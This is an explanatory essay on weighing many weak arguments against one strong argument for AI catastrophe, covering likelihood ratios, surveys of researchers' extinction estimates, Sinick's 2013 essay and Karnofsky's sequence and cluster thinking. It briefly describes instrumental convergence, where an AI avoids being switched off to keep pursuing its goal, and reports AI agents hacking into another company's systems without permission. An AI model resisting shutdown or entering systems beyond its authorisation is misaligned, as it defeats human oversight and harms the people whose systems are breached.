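# Many weak arguments or one strong argument for AI catastrophe

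## What the dispute is about, and how evidence adds up

People argue in two ways that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity. Some offer a *stack of arguments*, meaning several arguments for the same conclusion that are often weak on their own. Others offer a *chain of premises*, a single argument whose conclusion needs every premise to be true. Since 2013, writers in the rationalist and effective altruism communities, which overlap, have disagreed about which kind of support deserves more trust. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a website for discussing probability and reasoning. Effective altruists try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a related contrast between "sequence" and "cluster" thinking about decisions, which the reference entry *Sequence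 vs. cluster thinking* explains.

AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has used both styles. In August 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young published "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk" on the group's blog. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. The group's reference page, *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, collects reasons of the same loose kind. Humans dominate other animals because they are cleverer, so a cleverer "species" might come to dominate humans. Change might become too fast for people to follow or steer. Terrorist groups, now short of skilled labour, might be able to buy it. Competition might lead to outcomes that nobody wants. Machine learning researchers give extinction a probability well above zero.

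Somebody else, asked the same question, might answer with a numbered argument. The AI Impacts page has one of those too, and in outline it runs:

1. Some advanced AI systems will very likely pursue goals.
2. The combined goals of these systems may be bad.
3. These systems will probably be strong enough to get what they want even if people resist.
4. So there is some chance that the future will run against long-run human welfare.

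Anyone who rejects step 3 of this argument has no further reason to accept step 4, whereas a critic who rebuts one reason on the loose list still faces all the others. But AI Impacts considers the individual items weak. It calls the argument from cleverness "somewhat suggestive" and doubts that it is valid, because intelligence among animals does not generally go with dominance. Against the worry that people will lose control to faster and more competent machines, it points out that humans do not generally lose power by owning software far more capable than they are.

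The choice of style would matter less if people could estimate the risk from past cases, as an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires. But the permanent end of human control over the world has never happened and could happen only once. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to found modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). People therefore have to rely on arguments, and their estimates depend heavily on how they combine those arguments. Someone who treats ten reasons as ten separate pieces of support can quickly reach a high probability, while someone who treats them as ten phrasings of one worry will barely raise their estimate after the first. AI Impacts warns that it does not intend its arguments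 as "straightforwardly independent lines of evidence", and that they may be different ways of thinking about the same situation.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and how likely people think it is

*AI catastrophe* here means human extinction, or permanent loss of human control over the future, with advanced AI as the cause.

Extinction here means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction. People live all over the globe, some depend little on modern infrastructure, and some could adapt after the institutions around them had gone. An AI-driven process that wrecked the world's institutions would therefore need a further mechanism to kill the survivors. Loss of control, by contrast, requires nobody to die. Humans might live on, perhaps comfortably, while AI systems decide what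 happens and no human effort can reverse it. Arguments for extinction and arguments for loss of control can both count as arguments for AI catastrophe, even though they need quite different support.

One survey question comes close to this definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some of these researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers.

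AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). Across three wordings of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the surveyors suspect that the sample under-represents people at the leading AI companies.

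Some people who have worked at those companies give higher figures, though usually for a different event. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hinton called 10% over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate". In a statement cited in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a time span. The same work cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together.

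Some other figures look comparable but are not. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave a probability of 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The question covers many disasters well short of extinction but excludes a loss of control in which nobody dies. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the survey of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between the audience's and the researchers' answers partly to who chooses to attend such an event, and partly to a small change in the question's wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

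Differences in definitions and time spans explain only some of this spread, because the 1,321 researchers all answered the same question, worded the same way, and still gave answers from 0% to 100%. Presumably many of them had seen much the same arguments but gave them very different weight.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The standard way to say how much weight a piece of evidence deserves uses odds. A probability of 10% means that a claim is true in one case out of ten and false in the other nine, so its odds are 1 to 9. The odds before the evidence comes in are the *prior odds*, and the odds afterwards are the *posterior odds*. What links them is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

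posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients, 10 of whom have flu. The odds that any one of them has flu are 1 to 9. If 60% of patients with flu have a fever and 20% of the others do, fever is three times as probable with flu as without it, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, for a patient with a fever, which is a probability of 25%. Counting patients gives the same answer, because 6 of those with flu and 18 of the others have a fever, and 6 out of 24 is 25%.

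A likelihood ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. Evidence is weak when its ratio is close to 1. How far a given ratio moves the probability depends on the starting probability, or prior. A ratio of 3 raises a probability of 10% to 25%, but raises 0.1% only to about 0.3%. This is why people also dispute the prior. One of the general objections AI Impacts lists is that human extinction is rare, so it should start with a very low probability, which fallible reasoning should not then raise very far.

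The forecasting panel's answers contain a realistic ratio. A probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. For a forecaster who held both of the median figures, finding out that AI progress was rapid rather than slow would multiply the odds of a mass-death catastrophe by a little over 5. (They are medians of a group, so perhaps no single expert held exactly that pair.)

### When the ratios multiply

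Now suppose there are five pieces of evidence for a claim, each with a ratio of only 2. If the pieces are independent of one another both when the claim is true and when it is false, the ratios multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, the probability rises from 10% to 18%, then to 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. A single piece of evidence with a ratio of 32 would also raise it to 78%, so the arithmetic alone is no reason to prefer either many weak arguments or one strong one.

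Pieces of evidence are "independent in the right sense" when they are *conditionally independent*. This means that if we suppose the claim is true, learning one piece of evidence doesn't change how likely another is, and the same holds if we suppose the claim is false. The pieces can still be correlated overall. Fever and cough, for example, go together among a doctor's patients because flu causes both. If the two symptoms are uncorrelated among the patients with flu, and also among the patients without it, the doctor can count each symptom at its full ratio.

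A second thermometer reading fails this test. Once one reading shows a fever, the next will too, whether the patient has flu or something else, so its likelihood ratio, given the first reading, is close to 1. A doctor who took the temperature five times and multiplied the odds of flu by 3 each time would reach odds of 27 to 1, or about 96%, from a single fever. In general, the ratio for each new piece of evidence has to take account of the evidence already counted, which makes no difference if the pieces are independent but reduces the ratio to 1 if the new piece only repeats an earlier one.

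Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put the researchers' question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than that of the researchers' answers. If a reader treated each model's answer as very weak evidence that the danger is real, with a ratio of 1.1, and multiplied all 241 ratios, the product would be more than nine billion. But Kauk does not regard the answers as independent judgments. He thinks they probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts, and 18% of the explanations that came with the answers referred to surveys, experts or the like. So the 241 answers may contain little more information than the polls do.

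The same question arises for a set of arguments, though it is harder to see. AI Impacts includes expert opinion among its reasons for concern. If the experts formed their opinions by reading the other reasons on the list, anyone who counts expert opinion as a separate reason counts some of the others twice. Several arguments can also rely on the same premise, so they all fail if it is false.

A leading candidate for such a premise is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources, self-preservation and power. For example, people who want to open a bakery, sail round the world or put their children through university all do better with savings, good health and the freedom to make their own decisions, though they may not care about savings for their own sake. Similarly, an AI system with almost any goal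 would have reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not pursue the goal afterwards. How well the thesis holds for real AI systems is an open and partly empirical question.

### Arguments are not observations

The fever in the doctor's case is an observation, because it might not have been there and the doctor had to look. There are observations that bear on AI catastrophe too. The Los Angeles Times reported that in the summer of 2026 some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, and we can ask how much more probable such an event is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. Someone who sets out an argument in four numbered steps, however, has not found anything new in the world, but has drawn a consequence from claims the listener may already accept. A perfect reasoner, who had already worked out every consequence of their beliefs,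 would learn nothing from the argument and have no reason to change any probability.

Nobody reasons like that, and an argument can expose an inconsistency in a person's beliefs. If the numbered argument is stated without its "likely" and "may", its premises guarantee its conclusion. Suppose a listener thinks it 40% probable that all the premises are true, but has always put the conclusion at 10%. These probabilities are inconsistent, because the conclusion must be at least as probable as the premises all being true. The listener must raise the probability of the conclusion to 40% or more, lower that of the premises, or do some of each. The argument does not determine which. A listener with good independent grounds for the 10% may reasonably decide that one of the premises is less plausible than it looked.

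In a sense, meeting an argument is also an observation. The fact that somebody came up with an argument this good has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely such an argument is to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. For a mathematical proof the ratio is enormous, because false claims do not have sound proofs. For a loose analogy it may be barely above 1, because a resourceful person can find one for almost any claim. AI Impacts raises a problem of this kind with its own argument from speed. Fast change makes it harder for people to steer, but the same reasoning would support concern about a wide range of technologies. The group allows that this wider concern might be correct. But if most of those technologies turn out to be harmless, the fact that somebody can make the argument about AI does little to distinguish AI from the harmless ones.

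When someone gives an argument a ratio of 2, the most sensible reading is that an argument of that quality would turn up twice as often for a true claim as for a false one. A person who multiplies five such ratios to get 32 is assuming that, whether the claim is true or false, meeting the first argument made them no more likely to meet the other four.

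## The case for relying on many weak arguments

Jonah Sinick (2013), in *Many weak arguments vs. one relatively strong argument*, recommended relying on many weak arguments after he failed to find a decisive argument about AI. Sinick, a mathematician who had worked as a research analyst at GiveWell, wanted to know whether donors should pay for work on reducing the risk from AI. His training had taught him to look for one argument strong enough to settle a question. Such an argument needed several inputs, including a view about what sort of AI people would build by default. He spent a long time thinking and talking about this, and his opinion changed often and by a lot as he learned more. The same thing happened with other important questions that lacked clear-cut evidence.

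Meanwhile he noticed that some people seemed better at these questions than he was. New information supported their existing views more often than it supported his, and they gave reasons he thought too weak to mention. He eventually decided that they were collecting many weak, independent reasons and siding with whatever those reasons collectively supported, and he recommended the habit in a LessWrong essay. He did not count anyone's successful predictions, so this part of his case is only his impression of his acquaintances. The rest depends on a worked example.

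### The example of the quantitative degree

Sinick's example is the claim that students who could take either a quantitative degree or another degree would earn more, on average, if they took the quantitative one. He gives six arguments for this claim, and counterarguments to show that each is weak.

| Argument for the claim | Counterargument |
|---|---|
| Earnings by subject: the degrees that go with the highest earnings, such as electrical engineering and computer science, are quantitative. | The students may have had more ability or better-connected families to begin with. |
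| Well-paid jobs: outside medicine, law and management, the most prominent ones are in finance and software, which need quantitative skills. | School mathematics may be enough for these jobs, and harsher grading may keep students out of medical or law school. |
| Signalling: the subjects whose students have the highest average IQ are mostly quantitative, so the degree is a sign of intelligence to employers. | Employers may have other ways to spot intelligence, and low grades are a bad sign. |
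| Practice in reasoning: quantitative subjects have more objective measures of performance, so students can better test their beliefs. | Earnings may depend more on social connections, which students with heavy workloads have less time to make. |
| Conventional wisdom: most people believe the claim, and strong objections would probably have reached them. | Conventional wisdom is often wrong, and here it probably comes from the figures on earnings by subject. |
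| Contrarian friends: Sinick's clever friends like to attack conventional wisdom, and he has never heard them attack this. | They can attack only a few of the many things people believe, and may share some motive for believing this one. |

Someone who rejects the claim has to suppose that every argument for it fails, each for its own reason. Sinick compares this to Carl Sagan's story of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage and has a new excuse for every test that fails to find it. In Sinick's example, each of six arguments has a 50% chance of losing to its counterarguments, independently of the others. The chance that all six lose is then (½)⁶, or 1 in 64, which he gives as about 1.5%.

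He is about 90% confident in the claim, rather than 98.5%, because he says the counterarguments overlap, with the point about grades coming up twice. He considers 90% high enough to act on. In a later comment he wrote more generally that four to eight independent weak arguments are enough for confidence in a subtle judgment call.

### Testing the 1.5%

The arguments overlap well beyond grades. One commenter on the post objected that the figures on earnings by subject and the observation about well-paid jobs are not independent, because graduates of quantitative subjects earn more partly by getting those jobs. Sinick traces the conventional wisdom to the earnings figures, and his friends' silence matters only as a check on the conventional wisdom. If these four arguments are either all right or all wrong, the six amount to three independent ones, and the chance that all of them fail is 1 in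 8.

The result also depends heavily on the 50% figure, which Sinick picked for illustration. If each counterargument has a 70% chance of success, all six succeed 12% of the time, and if each has an 80% chance, all six succeed 26% of the time. When most people would call an argument weak, its counterargument may well succeed more than half the time.

A bigger problem is that 1 in 64 is the chance that all the arguments fail, which is different from the chance that the claim is false. The signalling argument survives if employers do take a quantitative degree as a sign of intelligence, but the claim is still false if the average student loses more through poor grades than they gain from that signal.

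Likelihood ratios give a better calculation. Suppose each argument that survives doubles the odds on the claim, and each one that fails leaves them unchanged. Suppose also that the odds start even. This is close to Sinick's starting point, since he says he thought the claim more likely than not, but with low confidence. With six independent arguments, each with a 50% chance of surviving, the possibilities are as follows.

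| Arguments that survive | Chance of this | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.4% | 67% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 80% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 89% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 94% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 97% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98% |

Someone who doesn't know which arguments survive should average over the rows, which gives 86%. If a surviving argument multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2, the average falls to 76%. Both figures still depend on the assumption that the arguments are independent.

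The six arguments also include none against the claim. A counterargument can at most cancel an argument for the claim, while an argument against the claim shifts the odds toward its being false. If three arguments survive but two sound arguments against the claim each halve the odds, the probability drops from 89% to 67%. Sinick replied in a follow-up post that if the claim were false, he would have come across more and stronger arguments against it, and that nobody had offered him any. This is some evidence, though the people who replied to him mostly wanted to discuss his method and had little reason to look for facts about graduate earnings.

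So 90% is a little high for this example. The method would give many people a lower probability of AI catastrophe, because they start well below even odds. The three surviving arguments that raise a probability of 50% to 89% raise one of 10% only to 47%, and there are also plenty of arguments against catastrophe.

### Why a single argument makes opinions swing

Sinick also wrote out a single, relatively strong argument about degrees. The argument is that many well-paid jobs need some quantitative skill, and that some people reach the necessary level only by taking the degree, while others need the degree to prove to employers that they have reached it. These benefits have to be weighed against harder courses and lower grades. He thought that a new student would find this argument useful, but less useful than the list. He had left out conventional wisdom and his friends' silence because they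 had no natural place in it. Because the argument combines the remaining considerations, anyone who learns something new has to think through the whole argument again.

A person who keeps meeting good objections will change their mind much more if they rely on a chain of premises than if they rely on a stack of independent arguments. Suppose a chain has five premises, each 95% likely given the ones before it. The chance that all five are true is about 77%. If a new consideration cuts our confidence in one of them to 50%, the chance for the whole chain drops to 41%. The stack in the previous section had five independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, which together raised a probability of 10% to 78%. If an objection completely refutes one of these arguments, the probability falls only to 64%.

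However, an opinion can be stable and still wrong. If AI catastrophe really does depend on a certain premise, someone who learns that the premise is doubtful should change their mind a lot, and a method that prevents this hides the problem. Sinick's complaint is more convincing if a single strong argument is usually a worse guide than it looks. He believes it is, because outside mathematics and the hard sciences, relatively strong arguments often rest on models that may be wrong in ways nobody has noticed, which makes the arguments much weaker than they appear.

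One of his commenters suggested the age of the Earth as a case where many weak arguments won. In the 1860s the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from how fast the Earth loses heat that it was at most 400 million years old, and he later cut this to between 20 and 40 million. Geologists used cruder evidence, such as how long layers of sediment take to build up, and many of them thought Kelvin's later figures were too low. They were right, since the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's mathematics was sound, but he had wrongly assumed that the Earth's interior was rigid and had no source of new heat. But the geologists' own estimates were often around 100 million years, which is also far too low.

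### The exchange over Penrose

The essay's example about Roger Penrose, one of the leading physicists of the late twentieth century, drew the sharpest criticism. Penrose holds that consciousness involves quantum effects and that ordinary computers cannot reproduce human intelligence. Sinick thought this very unlikely and had several fairly strong arguments against it. He wrote that in the past he would simply have concluded that Penrose was wrong, but that he now also gave some weight to the argument that great physicists are often right.

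Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and is best known for his warnings about AI, called this a worrying choice of example. He said that Penrose was wrong, so Sinick was promoting a new way of reasoning by showing that it had made him more sympathetic to a false conclusion. Yudkowsky added that anyone could produce many weak arguments against Penrose, and that Sinick seemed not to have looked for them because he already had a strong one.

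Sinick replied that he was only hedging, as people do when they wear seat belts although they expect to arrive safely. He didn't want one conversation with Penrose to overturn his whole outlook. Another commenter defended him, arguing that even if Penrose is wrong, that doesn't show Sinick was mistaken to change his mind, since we would also need to know his probabilities before and after. Someone who had put Penrose's chances of being right at one in a quadrillion would be wise to raise them.

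But Sinick added a note to the post conceding that the arguments, taken together, count against Penrose, so someone who adds up many weak arguments should become more confident that Penrose is wrong. The example illustrates a separate rule, which is to keep giving a little weight to an argument that has failed under scrutiny, as long as it has some real chance of being right.

How little became clear in a further exchange. A commenter proposed that Penrose's reputation might at first multiply the odds on his theory by 10, but that after the physicist Max Tegmark had done the calculations and found that the theory didn't work, the ratio should drop to about 1.01. Sinick agreed with the spirit of this, and thought that a probability of around 0.5% for Penrose's view was right to within a factor of ten either way. He objected only to the precision, because he thought that people who make up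 a number then tend to stick too close to it. (The same worry applies to his own 50%.)

Both rules matter for the AI Impacts list, where nearly every argument comes with an objection. Under the rule about damaged arguments, a reader should not drop the argument from cleverness just because AI Impacts doubts that it is valid, but shouldn't count it at full strength either. If all ten arguments are badly damaged, with ratios near 1.01, the product of those ratios is only about 1.1.

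### What critics granted and what Sinick clarified

One commenter sympathised with much of the post but denied that probability theory favours either approach. The arithmetic of ratios shows that he was right. He thought the real question was which mistakes people tend to make with limited time and reasoning power. LessWrong had attracted many people from mathematics and philosophy, where a single strong argument is the normal standard, so its readers probably relied on such arguments too much. GiveWell relied more on many weak arguments and had done well, which had impressed Sinick. But the commenter wanted better evidence before accepting that many weak arguments are more reliable in general.

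Sinick accepted that relying on many weak arguments and relying on one strong argument each fail badly in some situations, but he thought many weak arguments usually lead to better predictions about the human world. He named investment bubbles as an exception, because in a bubble a single cause can produce all of an investor's reasons. He also said that GiveWell uses both approaches, and that its page on insecticide-treated bed nets has examples of the more rigorous one.

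Another commenter set out a case for preferring a few strong arguments, citing the danger of motivated reasoning and the rule of thumb that a small fraction of things usually accounts for most of the effect. By that rule, the long tail of weak arguments would not matter, but several weak arguments can add a lot even to a strong one. Suppose that one argument has a likelihood ratio of 10 and that five others, all independent, have ratios of only 1.2. Starting from 10%, the strong argument alone raises the probability to 53%. The five weak ones multiply the odds by another 2.5 and raise it to 73%. The weak arguments can be ignored only if there are few of them, or if they repeat one another or the strong one.

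In his follow-up post, Sinick clarified that people should list weak arguments on both sides and consider them together, rather than pick a side, think of several weak arguments for it and declare the matter settled. When the stakes are high, he said, they should also ask their opponents for arguments. He now also said that combining both approaches works better than relying on weak arguments alone. This position is much more modest than the original post's title, and most of his critics could probably have accepted it.

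He also gave a procedure that avoids some of the trouble with counting arguments. It is to ask what the world would look like if a claim were true, write down four to eight independent predictions, and check them. This procedure replaces arguments with observations that could have come out the other way. We still have to ask how likely each prediction would be if the claim were false. For example, somebody who expects AI catastrophe might predict that AI agents will break into systems they have no permission to enter, and OpenAI's agents did so in the summer of 2026. But people who expect AI to cause only a long run of ordinary security failures would have predicted that too.

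### Cables, hammocks and leaky buckets

The preference for many arguments is much older than LessWrong. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the philosopher Charles Peirce wrote that philosophers should imitate the successful sciences and trust the "multitude and variety" of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. He thought their reasoning should be like a cable, which can be strong even if every fibre is slender, rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. He was arguing against René Descartes, who modelled philosophy on mathematical proof, as Haack (2020) explains in *From the Chain to the Cable*.

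But Peirce also requires the fibres to be "sufficiently numerous and intimately connected". This is compatible with Sinick's demand for independent arguments if the arguments support one another's conclusions but have different weaknesses. For instance, a theory that explains several unrelated facts connects them closely, but being wrong about one of the facts doesn't necessarily mean being wrong about the others.

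The economist Robin Hanson used a similar picture in *Ignorance About Intuitions* to describe a disagreement with his fellow economist Bryan Caplan. As Hanson saw it, Caplan pictured beliefs as a long metal chain with one end fixed to a solid foundation. Caplan would stay close to the few intuitions he was most sure of, because he thought each step of reasoning mainly adds errors. Hanson preferred to picture a hammock made of string and tied to hundreds of leaves. No single leaf is reliable, but the hammock can stay up if people tie each string to many others and keep repairing the broken ones. Hanson admitted he had little evidence for choosing between the two pictures. Holden Karnofsky, whose insights Sinick credits, later defended a related preference about decisions, which he called cluster thinking.

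Philosophers of religion have had the same debate about arguments for God's existence. Antony Flew said that if one leaky bucket doesn't hold water, there is no reason to think that ten will. Defenders of cumulative arguments, among them Richard Swinburne, reply that ten leaky buckets do hold water if you jam them together so that the holes in one sit against the solid parts of the next. According to *Philosophical Gerrymandering and Cumulative Case Arguments For Theism*, by the blogger exapologist (2007), Swinburne also distinguishes two kinds of good argument. A "C-inductive" argument raises the probability of its conclusion, while a "P-inductive" one makes the conclusion more probable than not. Several independent arguments that are each only C-inductive can together make a P-inductive case.

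Flew's objection works against deductive arguments that we know have false premises, since no number of them would support the conclusion. But we are seldom so sure that the premises are false. Suppose that two valid arguments for a conclusion each independently have a 40% chance of having true premises. Then there is a 64% chance that at least one is sound, which would be enough to establish the conclusion. By contrast, one surviving argument would not settle the question in the case of Sinick's six arguments about degrees.

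## Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Sinick asked how to judge whether a claim is true. GiveWell, his former employer, also had to choose between options that are hard to measure on one scale, such as bed nets for African villages, climate change research and campaigns against factory farming. It rated them on several criteria and preferred those that did well on many, although in theory a big enough advantage on one criterion should outweigh any weakness on the others. Some people found this approach very counterintuitive, and Karnofsky defended it in a June 2014 GiveWell post, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*.

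Someone who uses *sequence thinking* bases a decision on a single model of the world. They break the decision into key questions, make their best guess on each, and accept whatever conclusion follows. Someone who uses *cluster thinking* considers the decision from several perspectives and weighs the resulting conclusions against one another, limiting the weight of the uncertain ones. A perspective can be an elaborate model or a crude observation, such as that similar plans have turned out badly. Karnofsky considers both styles rough approximations of an ideal way of reasoning.

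### Two charities

His main example is a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research meant to improve the odds that people eventually colonise space.

A sequence thinker estimates how many lives Charity A saves per dollar from the cost of vaccinating a child and the effect on the child's risk of death. They halve the estimate because the costs may be higher and the evidence weaker than they look, and halve it again because the organisation may be less competent than it seems. For Charity B, they guess how much a year's work raises the chance of space colonisation and how many saved lives colonisation would be worth, multiply the two, and divide by the yearly budget. They cut this estimate by 95% because it is so speculative, by 75% for doubts about competence, by 80% because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and by another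 95% because charities like A have a better track record. Charity B's estimate is still higher, so they give to Charity B.

Karnofsky leaves the original estimates as letters, and he cuts Charity A's to a quarter of its value and Charity B's to 1/8,000. So Charity B wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times A's, which it easily could be if colonising space is worth billions or trillions of lives.

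A cluster thinker with the same facts gives a lot of weight to the calculation for Charity A, which shows a good cost per life saved and is probably not badly wrong. The calculation for Charity B comes out even better but relies on guesswork, so it gets only a little weight. Charity A also seems to be the better organisation, expert opinion seems to favour it, and similar charities have done well. The cluster thinker is fairly confident of these three points and chooses Charity A.

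Both thinkers calculate, but they treat the other considerations differently. The sequence thinker turns expert opinion into a factor of one fifth, which a large enough guess about space can outweigh. The cluster thinker counts it as a separate point in A's favour, which keeps its weight however large that guess becomes.

### Robustness, sandboxing and regression to normality

Karnofsky calls a view *robust* if it would probably stay the same after more information and reflection. A precise estimate may not be robust, since somebody can calculate the value of space colonisation to three decimal places and soon change their mind about it. By default, a sequence thinker would use the robust 50% probability that a fair coin lands heads in the same way as a guess that Charity B has a 50% chance of failing for some unforeseen reason, which is not robust at all.

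Karnofsky calls the limit on uncertain perspectives *sandboxing*, a programming term for running untrusted software where it can't damage anything else. If someone argues on shaky grounds that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, Karnofsky gives the argument no more weight than if it had put the advantage at 10 times. He won't let the argument have much influence on what he does, even if he doesn't think it is very probably false.

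Cluster thinkers have a related habit, *regression to normality*, of requiring a more robust argument the stranger the action it recommends. Karnofsky says they often do this by including "conventional wisdom is correct" among their perspectives, though they need not.

The two styles agree when a calculation is robust enough, as some calculations in engineering are. When it isn't, a cluster thinker may tell an opponent that the argument has no mistake they can find, but that they will still give it little weight. Karnofsky admits this can sound like a refusal to talk. But he says the opponent can still make progress by doing more work on a number that both sides already accept as a best guess, or by finding unrelated arguments for the same conclusion. For example, he took the case for giving to poor countries more seriously after learning that people he respected agreed with it and that aid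 agencies had helped eradicate smallpox.

### One bad estimate

The simplest reason to distrust a single model is that one bad number can ruin it. Karnofsky's example is Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing people when they die in the hope that a later society can revive them. Hanson listed ten propositions that all have to be true for this to work. He gave nine of them a probability of 80%, and gave 50% to the other, that brain science will have workable models of the relevant types of brain cell. The product is about 6.7%. In a passage that readers of his blog, Overcoming Bias, quoted back to him, Hanson valued a 5% chance of revival at $125,000 for somebody earning $50,000 a year, about the highest price of cryonics at the time.

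If one of the propositions at 80% should have had a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of revival falls to about 1 in 1.2 million. Similarly, one reader who commented on Hanson's post accepted his ten steps but put the proposition about brain cells at 0.1% and three others at 5%, 5% and 10%. The reader's ten figures multiply to about 1 in 7 million, though the reader miscalculated the product as one in a billion. At Hanson's valuation, a 1 in 7 million chance is worth about 34 cents.

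Other people's estimates vary widely too. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, a December 2012 blog post, lists six people's estimates of the chance of success, from 65% down to about 1 in 1,500. The author gave the lowest figure, mainly because he thought it 95% likely that current methods fail to preserve everything that matters. The other five put the chance of such a failure between 0% and 60%. He had been more hopeful until he read a single comment on LessWrong. People also disagree about what counts as success. Hanson expected revival to be a computer simulation, but according to a passage that a commenter quoted on Econlib (2010), a 5% chance of ten more healthy years would justify the expense and a 5% chance of a mere simulation would not.

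Leaving out a condition makes the estimate too high, just as overestimating the probability of one does. Karnofsky thinks both mistakes tend to make unusual plans look better than they are, so correcting them usually brings people back towards normal behaviour. This is plausible for plans that need many things to go right. But a list can also leave out a second way of succeeding, which makes the estimate too low. Hanson's list, for example, leaves out reviving the frozen body itself.

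In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Carl Shulman blamed the extreme results on people often counting the effects on future generations for one cause and ignoring them for another. If they made the most ambitious case for every serious option, he said, the options would not differ by ten orders of magnitude. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gaps, but thought the guesses it required were uncertain enough to decide the result by themselves.

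### Other reasons for using several perspectives

Karnofsky also says that cluster thinking is closer to how successful forecasters work. He cites the election forecaster Nate Silver and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who contrasted forecasters who combine many kinds of information ("foxes") with those who rely on one big idea ("hedgehogs"). If a forecasting system combines several models and one model's answer differs from the rest by a factor of ten billion, that model probably contains a coding error.

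The analogy is weaker for choosing charities. Robert Wiblin, another commenter, conjectured that cluster thinking improves the typical result, or the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, but may lower the average result. It would fail less often than sequence thinking, but its failures would come when one consideration really was far more important than the others. A forecaster who is wrong about one election in twenty has done well. But a donor who judges nineteen of twenty opportunities correctly and passes over one that is a thousand times better than the rest would have done better to get that one right and the other nineteen wrong. Karnofsky denied that the average suffers, because in several of his examples sequence thinking leads to plainly irrational acts.

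In one of these, a drunk person thinks of an argument that jumping from a height would be an excellent idea. They could try to allow for being drunk by lowering their estimate of the benefit, but they would be choosing the size of the correction while drunk. A fixed limit on the weight of strange arguments would protect them better. Sober people are more reliable, but Karnofsky thinks that many overestimate how much more rational they are than others. He similarly argues that amateur investors should assume a clever idea about a share is worth nothing, however high the return seems, because professionals have probably already thought of it.

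He also worries about fanatics, who can justify almost any harm by letting one enormous goal dominate every decision. Cluster thinking makes this harder, because the certain harm counts against the speculative benefit. But he concedes that it is far from a complete defence. A fanatic may wrongly believe that a doctrine is robust, and regression to normality favours a society's customs even when they are terrible.

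### Does the limit ignore what matters most?

Wiblin gave an example of what can go wrong. Suppose people who think the solar system is all that exists compare a charity that promotes space colonisation with one that helps people now. Since the solar system is huge, the space charity gets 5 out of 5 for potential impact, but it loses on the other criteria. Then scientists discover that there are 100 billion galaxies, each with 100 billion stars. The universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought, but the space charity's score can't go above 5, so the decision stays the same.

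Karnofsky replied that the decision might well be right. An ideal reasoner trying to do the most good could react this way. His reply is convincing if the main doubt is whether the charity does anything to bring about colonisation, because the discovery is no evidence about that. If the charity's effect is well established, though, the extra galaxies should matter, and a five-point scale would not reflect them.

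Wiblin thought that sequence thinkers have the opposite problem, since they are vulnerable to *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for a dollar and promises to do something astronomically good with it, so that even a tiny chance of the promise being true seems to justify paying. Karnofsky wants to refuse the stranger, but he would gladly pay a dollar for a reliable 10 in N chance of saving N lives, even if N were astronomically large. Both cases combine an enormous benefit with a tiny probability, so the difference has to come from how robust the probability is.

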